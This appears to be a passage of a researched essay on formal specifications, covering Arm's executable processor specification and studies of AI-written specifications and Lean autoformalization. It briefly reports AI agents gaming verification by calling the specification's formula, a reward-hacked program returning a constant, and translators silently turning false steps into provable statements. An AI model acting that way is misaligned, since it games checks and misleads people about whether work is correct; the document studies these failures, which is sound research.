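kirancodes compares the result to CompCert's, with errors only where the proofs stop. The comparison is a little generous to the proofs. The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas the fuzzers fed it damaged and hostile ones. Much of the credit for the missing memory errors probably belongs to the Lean language, as the attacking agent itself concluded. The benefit is real all the same. In 2026 the developers of the C original fixed a bug that could write up to 8 MB beyond the end of a 32 KB buffer, according to the release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*.

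## How Arm tested the specification of its processors

Two of the bugs that Csmith found in CompCert came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. People who write proofs about compiled code can seldom check such a model thoroughly. Arm, which designs the processors in most mobile phones, was better placed to do so. Over more than five years, Alastair Reid, a researcher at Arm, turned the company's manuals into a specification that a computer could run, tested it like a program, and then proved that it satisfies most of a separate set of rules.

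Arm licenses its architecture to more than 15 other companies, which build compatible processors. The architecture sets out what each instruction does, which memory a program may touch and how the processor reacts when something goes wrong. Manufacturers made 21.3 billion chips with Arm-compatible processors in 2017, according to Reid's thesis *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), which reprints the main papers on the project.

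### Turning the manual into a program

The project covered two architectures, A-class for phones and tablets and M-class for microcontrollers in embedded devices. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) reports that their documentation came to more than 6,000 pages, with 1,570 instruction encodings and over 50,000 lines of pseudocode. Pseudocode resembles a programming language but is written for human readers. Arm's pseudocode for the compare instruction, for example, takes a few lines to read two registers, subtract one from the other and record whether the result was zero or negative.

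Reid worked out a consistent grammar and meaning for the pseudocode, partly by negotiating with the architects who wrote it, and built an interpreter to run it. This made the specification executable, meaning that it can be used to compute what the processor should do next from its current state. Testers can therefore run a program on it and compare the result with the correct one.

Fixing the syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, but most of these errors would have confused a tool and not a reader. The gaps were more serious. Some places had a comment instead of code, and the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English sentences scattered through the manual. Writing it as code meant settling details such as what happens when the fetch fails. Reid had to add 8,190 lines before the whole specification would run.

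### Tests written for real chips

Arm already had over 11,000 programs for testing whether a processor conforms to the 64-bit part of the A-class architecture and over 3,500 for M-class, not counting tests of debugging and of several processors working together. Each program reports whether it passed. The A-class programs execute more than 2.5 billion instructions in total, which would have taken months on the first version of the interpreter, so Reid had to make it many times faster. By 2016 the M-class specification passed every test. The A-class specification passed every test except 1% of the memory tests and 2% of the tests for switching between 32-bit and 64-bit programs.

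A failed test did not always mean that the specification was wrong. In one case the pseudocode conflicted with the English text of the manual. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and someone had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects told Reid that the pseudocode was right. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, because the English text, the simulator and the altered test all agreed.

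Randomly generated instruction sequences exposed an error in an instruction in M-class's new security features. Reid also traced how information flowed through the specification to see whether secret data could reach code that should not have it. This revealed places where the specification failed to express what the architects intended, as well as possible attacks they had never considered. In the latter cases, the requirement itself was at fault.

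### Comparison with processor designs

Next, Reid and Arm's hardware engineers translated the specification into Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A model checker then searched for any sequence of instructions, up to a fixed length, on which a processor design and the specification would behave differently. It found defects in all five processors that Arm checked this way during development.

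The comparison found no errors in the published specification, but it corrected the team's understanding of one rule. Arm marks some instruction encodings "unpredictable", which leaves a processor free to do almost anything within its current privileges. The team had assumed that such an instruction does nothing if it is conditional and its condition is false, but the architects had recently clarified that it remains unpredictable even then. Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal the misunderstanding, because an unpredictable instruction has no correct result to test for. The comparison mostly covered the instructions and left out the memory system, the security mechanisms and the handling of errors, so it didn't show that those parts of the specification were right.

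### Rules for the specification itself

All these checks compare the specification with something that already exists, which is a problem when architects add new features. In *Are natural language specifications useful?*, Reid imagines a register that only privileged code may read. The pseudocode has a check at every place that reads the register, but it doesn't state anywhere that the register is privileged. If an architect later adds an instruction that reads the register without a check, all the old tests still pass, because none of them uses the new instruction.

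The missing statements were in the English text, some of which described the architecture as a whole. Reid took 50 pages of the 1,200-page M-class manual and translated suitable rules into formal ones. One of them concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops because it has hit a fault that it has no way to report. The manual lists the only ways out, which are a cold reset, a warm reset, entry to the debugging state and an exception of higher priority. (An exception is an event, such as a memory fault or a signal from a device, that makes the processor interrupt its work and run a routine called a handler.) The formal rule is close to the English:

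Fell(LockedUp) ⇒ Called(TakeColdReset) ∨ Called(TakeReset) ∨ Rose(Halted) ∨ Called(ExceptionEntry)

Here "Fell" means that something was true before the step and false after it, "Rose" means the reverse, and "Called" means that the specification ran the named function during the step. The condition about priority went into a separate rule.

Many English rules repeated the pseudocode in much the same structure, so they were prone to common-mode failure, in which two descriptions contain the same mistake. To avoid this, Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, concentrated on rules that cut across the whole architecture and that processor designers could review without knowing formal verification.

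Reid, in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, counts 38 invariants, which should hold in every state, and 23 properties, which should hold of every step. A solver, a program that searches for a case in which a formula fails, had to establish two things:

1. All the invariants hold after the processor is switched on.
2. If all the invariants hold before a step, then all the invariants and properties hold after it.

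As in the proof of insertion sort, the two together cover runs of any length, except those that reach unpredictable behaviour. The solver needed the 15,000-line specification as a single formula, which ran to about 500,000 lines for processors without the optional security extensions and 750,000 for processors with them.

There were 315 statements to prove, counting both versions and some routine checks. The solver proved 299, found counterexamples to 3 and ran out of time on 13, of which seven were invariants. Every proof about a step assumes all the invariants, so one false invariant could undermine those proofs. Reid presented the method as a way to find bugs, not as a guarantee.

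### An error that needed three things to go wrong

Before an M-class processor runs a handler, it saves its current state on a stack, an area of memory for temporary data. It has more than one stack, so it also records which one was in use, in bit 2 of a register called LR. The architects knew that the specification sometimes got this bit wrong. Reid asked them how they could tell that the bug had occurred, but not what caused it, and wrote a rule from the symptom alone:

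Past(CONTROL.SPSEL) = LR⟨2⟩

The SPSEL field selects the stack, and "Past" gives its value before the step. The rule applies whenever the processor takes an exception, unless the same step also involves a reset or a return from an earlier exception.

The solver produced a counterexample in which an exception occurs and the processor fails to save its state on the stack, which is a second fault. No handler can deal with this fault, for instance because the processor is already running the highest-priority handler, so the processor locks up. The bit must still be correct then, because an engineer will need it to diagnose the problem with a debugger. Reid applied the architects' proposed repair and ran the solver again, and the rule held.

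A reader of the specification would have had to consider all these circumstances together. The rule is one line long and refers to none of them, so it is far easier to judge.

### Twelve errors in a well-tested specification

The rules exposed 12 errors in the formal specification, all of which Arm fixed, and nine problems in the English text. Some of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as a variable with no initial value and a check placed after the action it should have guarded. Parts of the debugging specification ignored a signal that should have switched debugging off. The specification also passed a variable that was true for "secure" to a function in which true meant "not secure".

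Two of the 12 errors affected security. Reid considered the most serious error to be in the specification for processors without the security extensions. These processors should treat every memory access as non-secure, but in one case the specification treated an access as secure. This version of the specification had received much less testing than the one with the extensions. None of the 12 errors had affected actual processors, thanks to Arm's extensive tests and the overlap between the English text and the pseudocode. But anyone proving software correct against the formal part alone would have relied on the errors without knowing it.

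### Are the rules just another specification?

The rules are themselves a specification, so they can also be wrong, and they did contain mistakes. In a rule about entering lockup, one statement had been true only of the previous architecture. Another gave the program counter (the address of the current instruction) as a debugger sees it, which is four less than the value a program sees. A third could be read in two ways. Reid found these problems because the rule and the specification conflicted.

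That is the main reply to the objection. Let Beh(S) be as before, and write Beh(M) for the behaviours the rules allow. A complete proof shows that

Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(M).

A wrong behaviour in Beh(S) can then go undetected only if it is also in Beh(M), which requires two matching mistakes, as Fonseca and colleagues argued for code and its specification. For example, if the specification lets ordinary programs read a privileged register, a mistaken rule about lockup would not hide the error. The rule about that register would also have to wrongly permit the same access.

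But a missing rule permits everything, so an error in any part of the architecture that the rules do not mention can go undetected without a second mistake. Reid wrote no rule requiring the add instruction to add, and left such matters to the existing tests. The proof also does not detect a specification that is too strong. A processor that never left lockup would satisfy the rule about leaving it, because the rule covers only what must have happened if the processor does leave. Tests that check for a particular result are better at catching such errors.

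The reply also holds only if nobody adjusts the rules to fit the specification. When an English rule was ambiguous, Reid typically formalized several readings, kept the one that the specification satisfied, and asked the architects whether they had meant that one. Without the architects' confirmation, this procedure would copy the specification's errors into the rules.

*Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* later took this approach further with a machine-checked proof about Morello, an experimental Arm processor. The proof shows that Arm's official specification of Morello has the design's fundamental security property, roughly that software cannot give itself access to memory it could not already reach.

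### What a new program lacks

Reid mostly credits the number of different groups using the specification. Hardware engineers needed each instruction to be right and test writers needed the same of the exceptions, so they found different errors. Every correction went into the master copy from which Arm also produces its manuals. An earlier attempt to replace the manual with something more formal had failed, probably because it needed every group to agree at once. Reid persuaded the groups one at a time, for example by adding a feature that showed test writers which lines of the specification their tests never reached.

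A specification with many users can still contain many errors if they don't check it against anything. Ghidra, a popular tool for analysing programs without their source code, includes descriptions of processors. *InSPECtor* (Chesser, Quirk and colleagues, 2026) compared its descriptions of five kinds of processor, including Arm's, with reference hardware and found 125 distinct bugs. Arm's groups, by contrast, ran the specification against tests and designs that other people had written.

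If Arm succeeds in deriving everything from one specification, it loses a way of noticing errors. Its definition of the architecture used to be spread over the manual, the simulator and the tests, and contradictions between them could reveal mistakes. Reid hoped that the separate rules and the variety of users would make up for this loss. Alglave (2026) reports in *On the Role of Prose in Specifications* that Arm's A-class manual has grown to 17,153 pages and that its pseudocode now uses a language with a formal definition. Alglave, whose team at Arm maintains that language, doubts that everything can come from a single source and considers disagreement between descriptions useful during development.

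A new program that someone asks an AI to write has almost none of these advantages. It has no test suite from earlier versions, no competing implementations and perhaps only one user. Its proof can use a processor model shared with other projects, as Anthropic's proofs for RISC-V code do, but the program's own specification is new. There may be no architect to consult about it, only the person who requested the program.

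Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, recommend writing executable specifications that can decide whether an observed behaviour is allowed, and continuously testing the code against them. The specification can be written in the same language as the program if necessary. Developers can do this today with ordinary tools, whereas the large specification projects of the past each took a substantial group many years.

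A second description also takes little effort to produce now, since an AI can write high-level rules as easily as code. But if the same model derives the program, the specification and the rules from the same request, it may misread the request the same way each time, and then comparing the three won't reveal the mistake. The rules are much more useful if the person who made the request writes a few of them, or at least supplies some inputs and their expected outputs.

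## AI-written specifications tested against programming problems

A few inputs with their expected outputs are enough to start testing a specification, even before anyone has written the program. Programming contests supply many such examples, so researchers use contest problems to measure how often AI systems write faithful specifications. Success rates in 2026 ranged from about 25% to more than 80%, depending on the model, the specification language and whether the model was also given a faulty program.

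### Scoring without a reference answer

Lahiri describes a way to test a specification without a model answer in a formal language. The specification is too strong if it rejects a correct pair of input and output, and usually too weak if it still accepts the pair after someone has altered the output.

The specification that GPT-4 wrote for the common elements of two lists, the one that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", shows how this works. Write a and b for the two lists and r for the result. Besides forbidding duplicates, the specification required that, for every x,

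x ∈ r ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b).

For a = [1, 2, 3] and b = [2, 3, 4], the correct result, r = [2, 3], satisfies the formula. If a tester changes r to [2, 3, 7], the specification rejects it, because 7 is in neither list. But it accepts [2] or the empty list, because the formula doesn't require every element shared by a and b to be in r. Replacing "implies" (⇒) with "if and only if" (⇔) repairs the formula. Both short results then fail, since 3 is in a and b but not in r.

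The outcome of the test depends on which alterations the tester tries. Someone who only added items to the output would have found nothing wrong. Some alterations also leave the output correct, as when [2, 3] becomes [3, 2] and the order doesn't matter. Lahiri therefore measures the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects, without requiring it to reject them all. In the evaluation that included this example, automatic scoring also found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

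A formula that begins "for every x" is hard to test directly, because there are infinitely many whole numbers to try. One solution is to turn each test into a small theorem and have an AI prove it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 164 short programming problems in the proof language Rocq. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28%. That figure probably reflects its skill at proving as much as its skill at specifying, because a failed proof doesn't show whether the specification is wrong or the model couldn't find a proof. Given specifications written by human experts, the same model proved that they accepted all the correct input-output pairs for only 50 of the 164 problems.

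The other solution is to restrict "for every x" to a finite range and compile the formula into a program that gives a definite answer for each test.

### Vacuity checks and deliberate alterations

A verifier can check for vacuity without test cases by trying to prove that the precondition is false for every input, or that the postcondition is true for every output. If either proof succeeds, the specification is vacuous. Hardware engineers at IBM had this problem long ago. According to a report quoted in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), about 20% of their formulas were typically trivially true on the first run, and each time this pointed to a real mistake.

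A specification's inputs need their own tests, because tests that look only at outputs can miss a precondition that excludes valid inputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the program was meant to handle.

In mutation testing, the tester alters a correct program instead of its output, for example by changing < to ≤, and reruns the verifier. If the altered program behaves differently and still passes, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues used the same idea when they disabled pieces of IronFleet. *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of contest problems, gets more natural mistakes by having a language model write five plausible but flawed versions of each program and using their wrong outputs as tests.

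In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a specification and another writes a program for it. The paper combines mutation testing with a search for cheating. The second agent can cheat by writing a program that simply calls the formula in the specification, which passes verification without solving the problem. AI systems do find such shortcuts when their training rewards them for successful proofs. In one task from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number earned the reward.

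### Tests written by rival programmers

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Codeforces has official tests for each problem, but it also lets competitors attack each other's programs. Once a program has passed the official tests, a rival can submit an input designed to break it, called a hack. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, it becomes a test of the precondition. If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, the input and the wrong answer become a test of the postcondition. Agarwal and colleagues sorted all the tests into four kinds, shown here for the problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list:

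| Test | A faithful specification | Example | Average per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accepts it | find 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | 80 |
| Invalid input | rejects it | find 2 in [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted | 21 |
| Correct output | accepts it | position 1, counting from 0 | 78 |
| Wrong output | rejects it | position 3, which also holds a 20 | 55 |

AI agents wrote the specifications for Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. They had 75 minutes and $2.50 of computation for each problem. They could try their drafts on three sample tests, all of which a correct specification should accept. A specification counted as faithful only if it passed every test, including the hidden ones.

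Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, often because their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% without the tests that a specification should reject, so for almost one problem in five its specification accepted all the valid tests but failed to reject at least one invalid one.

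Results on the same problem varied between runs. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 56% to 58% of the problems in each of three runs. It succeeded on 35% of them in all three runs and on 76% in at least one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed one time in ten even on the easiest problems.

Several of the failed specifications were nearly correct. In one problem, the numbers in a range must be split into pairs with no common factor. GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows the pair 3 and 6. In another problem, the task is to choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a formula for comparing two rectangles this way but never used it. Its specification accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, although the list also contained sticks for a 1 by 1 square, with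 a value of 16. The specification from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, accepted sticks of length 12 that were not in the list.

Other specifications were too strong. For a problem about overlapping rectangles, both GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the guarantee that some point lies in all the input rectangles except at most one. A correct program may rely on this guarantee, and without it the program's proof would fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a needlessly complicated postcondition for a problem about circles, which rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same problem with a simpler postcondition.

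### Right program, wrong specification

The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues could test GPT-5.3 Codex's ordinary programming on 187 of the problems for which it wrote a faulty specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (82%).

Part of this gap comes from the language, since models have seen far more Python than Verus, and 54 of the 245 faulty specifications did not compile. But writing a specification is also a different task from writing a program, because a specification has to separate all the right answers from all the wrong ones, while a program only has to produce one right answer. In the pairing problem, a program can pair each number with the next, because neighbouring numbers never share a factor greater than 1. The program never has to test for common factors, but the specification does.

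When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it caught most of the errors but approved 49 of the 191 specifications (26%) that had compiled but failed a test. It also disputed 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. The AI judges in *claimcheck* similarly missed about a quarter of one kind of defect in Dafny specifications.

### What the tests miss

Passing all the tests is weaker evidence about a specification than failing one. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 762 Rust tasks that came with reference specifications. Five models, working in several setups, made 13,716 attempts to write a specification together with a proof. Verus accepted about half of them, and 7,081 of these could be scored. Input and output tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted specifications. Among those that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

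The remaining specifications are not all wrong, because the prover can fail to prove two specifications equivalent even when they are. Of the accepted specifications, 42.3% passed the tests, the vacuity check and the comparison with the reference without a warning. Of those with a warning, 44.7% had concrete evidence for it, either a failed test or a proof of vacuity. Vacuity was rare, affecting 104 specifications.

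One of the generated specifications was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to be as long as the shortest list but did not require it to be in the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9].

To find gaps in the tests, Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications they had proved equivalent to the reference. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes. One change they missed was the deletion of the condition N > 0. Every invalid input in the tests also broke a second condition, that the list has N items, so the changed specification still rejected them all. Detecting a missing condition requires an invalid input that breaks only that condition.

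The tests detected none of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stronger. Their correct outputs came from running the reference program, so they could not detect a stronger postcondition that this program happened to satisfy, even though other correct programs might violate it. Similarly, a sorting specification that fixes the order of equal records would pass if the reference program kept that order.

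Reference specifications also contain errors. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious, partly because several models had independently written stronger specifications, and found probable defects in 36. The reference for a function that returns the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array, but all 11 accepted AI-written specifications did. After the researchers added this condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to it. Nair and colleagues found a reference for the area of a triangle in which a misplaced condition made the formula apply only when the base was zero, so it allows an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3.

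In the same work, 357 of 469 apparent failures came with errors in the testing program, so they were not evidence against the specifications.

Acceptance rate is a poor guide to which model writes the best specifications. In one setup, the share of tasks on which Verus accepted the model's specifications was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but the two did not clearly differ in how often their specifications matched the reference. Both models, and GPT-4o, which was also compared, are old by the standards of late 2026, so their absolute scores are probably out of date, but the kinds of error the tests miss do not depend on the model.

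### Specifications for programs that may be wrong

People often want to know whether an existing program is correct, and they may give the AI both the requirement and the program. Wang and colleagues, whose equation Beh(S) = Beh(R) defines a faithful specification, tested this case with 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models wrote a specification for each program without any hint that it might be wrong. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification. If a program is wrong and its specification is faithful, the proof fails.

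Wang and colleagues could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs: 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 24.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 24.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the other specifications were invalid, failed for the wrong reason or could not be classified.

A specification can let a wrong program pass in two ways. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts from 0 and replaces it only with a larger number. For [−3, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1. A weak specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every item, which is true of 0 here. A misled specification copies the bug, for instance by requiring the result to be the largest of 0 and the items, so the program satisfies it too. A faithful specification requires the result to be at least as large as every item and to be one of the items, so the proof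 fails.

GPT-5.5 wrote 727 valid specifications for wrong programs, and 33 of them let the program pass. Wang and colleagues classified 27 of the 33 as misled and 6 as weak. Misled specifications also outnumbered weak ones for the other two models, though by smaller margins.

The exact split between misled and weak specifications is uncertain because it rests on an automatic rule, which runs the program on test cases and records any violations of the specification. If a specification was copied from the program's own bug, the program never violates it, so the published rule seems to count some misled specifications as weak. The hand-made labels are better evidence. People classified 150 specifications and found 48 misled and 27 weak.

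Weak and misled specifications need different remedies. A weak specification lacks a condition, which mutation testing may reveal. A misled specification describes the behaviour of a faulty program. It can be detailed and precise, and it may get a perfect score in mutation testing because any change to the program's behaviour violates it. Only a comparison with the requirement, or with outputs from another source, exposes the error.

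### How much a passed proof is worth

The share of wrong programs that passed looks small, at 33 out of 903 for GPT-5.5. But few correct programs passed either. Someone who sees a successful proof wants to know how often the program behind it is wrong, and the published counts give the answer for this collection:

| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs among all passes |
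|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

With equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, the shares in the last column would be about 13%, 33% and 39%. These error rates are high for something people call a proof, and they come entirely from the specifications.

With GPT-5.5, no wrong program with nested loops passed, but only 5 of the 172 correct ones did, mostly because Frama-C could not complete the proofs. A stronger prover would not necessarily help, because it would let more correct programs pass but also more wrong programs whose specifications copy their bugs.

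For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in plain language what the program has done at each step and then judges whether the program is correct. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones, so approval was about 14 times as likely for a correct program as for a wrong one. For a passed proof, measured on the larger collection, the ratio was only about seven. In this experiment, checking a program informally against the requirement gave better evidence of correctness than formally proving it against an AI-written specification.

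### Why the pass rate rewards copying

In tests with correct programs, Wang and colleagues also varied what the models saw. When the three models saw only the code, 341 of 1,500 specifications were proved. The number fell to 277 when the models also saw the requirement, and to 139 when they saw the requirement with only the function's name and types instead of the full code.

One problem illustrates the difference. It defines a shape that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by all the cells that touch its sides. The program computes the number of cells after n − 1 steps with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the requirement, it described the step-by-step growth, in which the nth shape has 4(n − 1) more cells than the one before. This specification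 is closer to what the problem asks, but proving that it matches the formula takes an induction that Frama-C could not find by itself.

Judging the two methods by the number of successful proofs would therefore favor the one that does not use the requirement. Ignoring the requirement does no harm when the program is correct, but when the program is wrong, it can lead to specifications that reproduce the program's errors.

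Repeated correction carries the same risk. Wang and colleagues let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's response, with an AI judge deciding when to stop. This process, together with a first step that considered only the requirement, raised the number of successful specifications for correct programs from 277 to 364. It also helped the two weaker models when the programs were wrong. For GPT-5.5, the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs peaked after the first round of repair and then fell, so later rounds spoiled some that had been right.

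The models may be able to do better than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues switched off thinking mode, so the models answered without working through the problem first. Their automatic method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid specifications, many of them elaborate, and counted these as failures. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 of GPT-5.5's specifications faithful, while the automatic method recognised 7. On the other hand, contest problems are short and have unusually careful descriptions, which most software lacks.

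### Newer models and real software

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects instead of contest problems. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires every point of the plot to lie inside a box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, any box large enough to contain the plot would satisfy the specification.

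Ma and colleagues used the correct fix to build reliable reference specifications, though no such fix is available when an issue is new. They required both the original faulty code and slightly altered versions of the corrected code to fail verification. AI auditors then tried to find incorrect programs that passed or correct programs that failed.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones usually covered only part of the required behaviour. Ordinary tests did not make up for this, since about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

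By November 2026, researchers had started to use test scores to train models as well as to grade them. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) paired each postcondition with a second version that a computer can run, and rewarded a model when its specifications passed the tests and satisfied AI judges. After training, a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 84.3% of 300 programming problems, up from 14.3%. It outperformed every frontier model in the comparison, and reached 90.5% on an older set of problems.

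"Acceptable" here means that the tests and the judges found no fault, but these checks can miss errors. AI models also wrote the reference specifications and programs for the 300 problems, and these had passed the same kinds of check. Human reviewers then found errors in 21 of the problems, and attempts to prove the programs correct exposed one more. That is about 7% of the problems, and the share could be higher for a model trained to pass the checks. Nine of the errors came from misunderstanding the problem and appeared in both versions of the postcondition, so proving that the two versions agree could not have revealed them.

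## AI translations that change the meaning of the original

Contest problems come with inputs and expected outputs, so a faulty specification has a fair chance of failing a test, but most of what people want to formalize has no tests. Research on autoformalization has mostly dealt with mathematics, where a translator can change a sentence's meaning and still produce a formal statement that looks normal and even has a proof.

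A Lean translation of "If a, b and c are real numbers with a > b and b > c, then a > c" declares three real numbers, lists the two assumptions, states the conclusion, and puts the placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go. Lean compiles the statement if its grammar and types are correct, for instance if it compares numbers only with numbers. If the original sentence ended with "then c > a" instead, it would be false, and a faithful translation would have to be false too. A translator that still wrote a > c would produce a true statement that compiles but changes the meaning of the original.

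### Why translators repair what they are given

Developers can check automatically whether a statement compiles, and often whether a prover can prove it, but they have no such check for meaning. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) note in *The Faithfulness Gap* that translations are therefore usually filtered by compiling and proving. Filtering by proof removes false statements, including faithful translations of false originals. If a translator is trained on the remaining statements, its training data will contain few examples of errors it should have kept. Prompts have a similar bias. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) says that prompts for autoformalization systems normally ask for Lean that compiles, and suggests that rewarding the systems for preserving gaps and errors might make them more faithful.

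Correcting mistakes in the original during translation does little harm to someone who wants a library of true theorems. But it defeats the purpose when people use autoformalization to find mistakes, for example in a language model's reasoning. Similarly, if the translator resolved a contradiction in a program requirement without reporting it, the person who wrote the requirement would never learn of it.

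### False steps that become provable

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translators do this. It used 12,784 reasoning steps from maths solutions that human experts had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 wrote a plausible but false version of each step. Three models judged 97.8% of these alterations effective on average, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove each translation or its negation.

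Error induction is one of two results that reveal an unfaithful translation even if nobody knows the correct one. It occurs when the translation turns a true step into a false statement. For example, one step relied on a³ + b³ + c³ = 3, where a, b and c are the three solutions of x³ + 3x − 1 = 0. The translator Herald kept only the fact that abc = 1. The prover refuted the translated statement with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1 instead of 3.

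In silent correction, a false step becomes a provable statement. One original step assumed a real number x with 3^x = 5 and concluded that 3^(x+2) = 45, which is right because 3^(x+2) = 3² · 3^x = 9 · 5. The altered step concluded 51. Kimina, another translator, kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number:

x ∈ ℕ, 3^x = 5 ⊢ 3^(x+2) = 51

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the assumption. The prover showed that x could be at most 2, ruled out 0, 1 and 2, and derived the conclusion from the contradiction. The statement is vacuous, so the prover could have derived 52 in the same way. Kimina had correctly made x a real number when the conclusion was 45. The translation's equation and conclusion match the altered step, so someone comparing the two would have to notice that the translation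 used ℕ instead of ℝ.

False steps became provable in several other ways:

| System | False step | Lean statement | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The right number is back |
| GPT-5.2 | The line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | The geometry is gone |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = paid + cost, then change = paid + cost | It assumes its own conclusion |
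| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, for natural numbers n | Lean rounds the division of natural numbers down, so both sides are 0 |

Only StepFun's translation is a correction. The other three keep the false claim but remove whatever made it false, which is arguably worse, because the claim then seems to have been proved.

Four of the eight systems were small models fine-tuned, or trained further, to translate into Lean. All four often turned false steps into provable statements. The most capable of them, Goedel, turned the fewest true steps into false statements, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues consider this a likely side effect of training on correct proofs. The four general models (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7) made silent corrections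 less often. Claude and Gemini also had fewer detected failures overall than Goedel on every problem set.

The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning alone causes the problem, because the general models are also much larger, and their prompt included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors and an example of a false sum translated without correction. They still produced translations like those in the table, which suggests that an instruction helps but doesn't remove the problem.

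The true rate of unfaithful translation is probably higher than the measured rate for all eight. The prover was a small model with two attempts per statement, and it missed some proofs. The method also cannot detect a translation that keeps the truth value but loses the content, so a system that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### How many translations that compile are faithful

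AI translations can also change the meaning of a correct original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 227 statements from four university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could look up definitions and try again after an error message, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of them. Two AI judges accepted translations of 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed an error in 54. At least 23.8% of the agent's translations therefore compiled but changed the meaning of the original.

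One of the 54 came from the statement that a nonempty set of n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The Lean version follows this almost word for word. But Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A reader who knows matrices but not this convention has no reason to object to the translation. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

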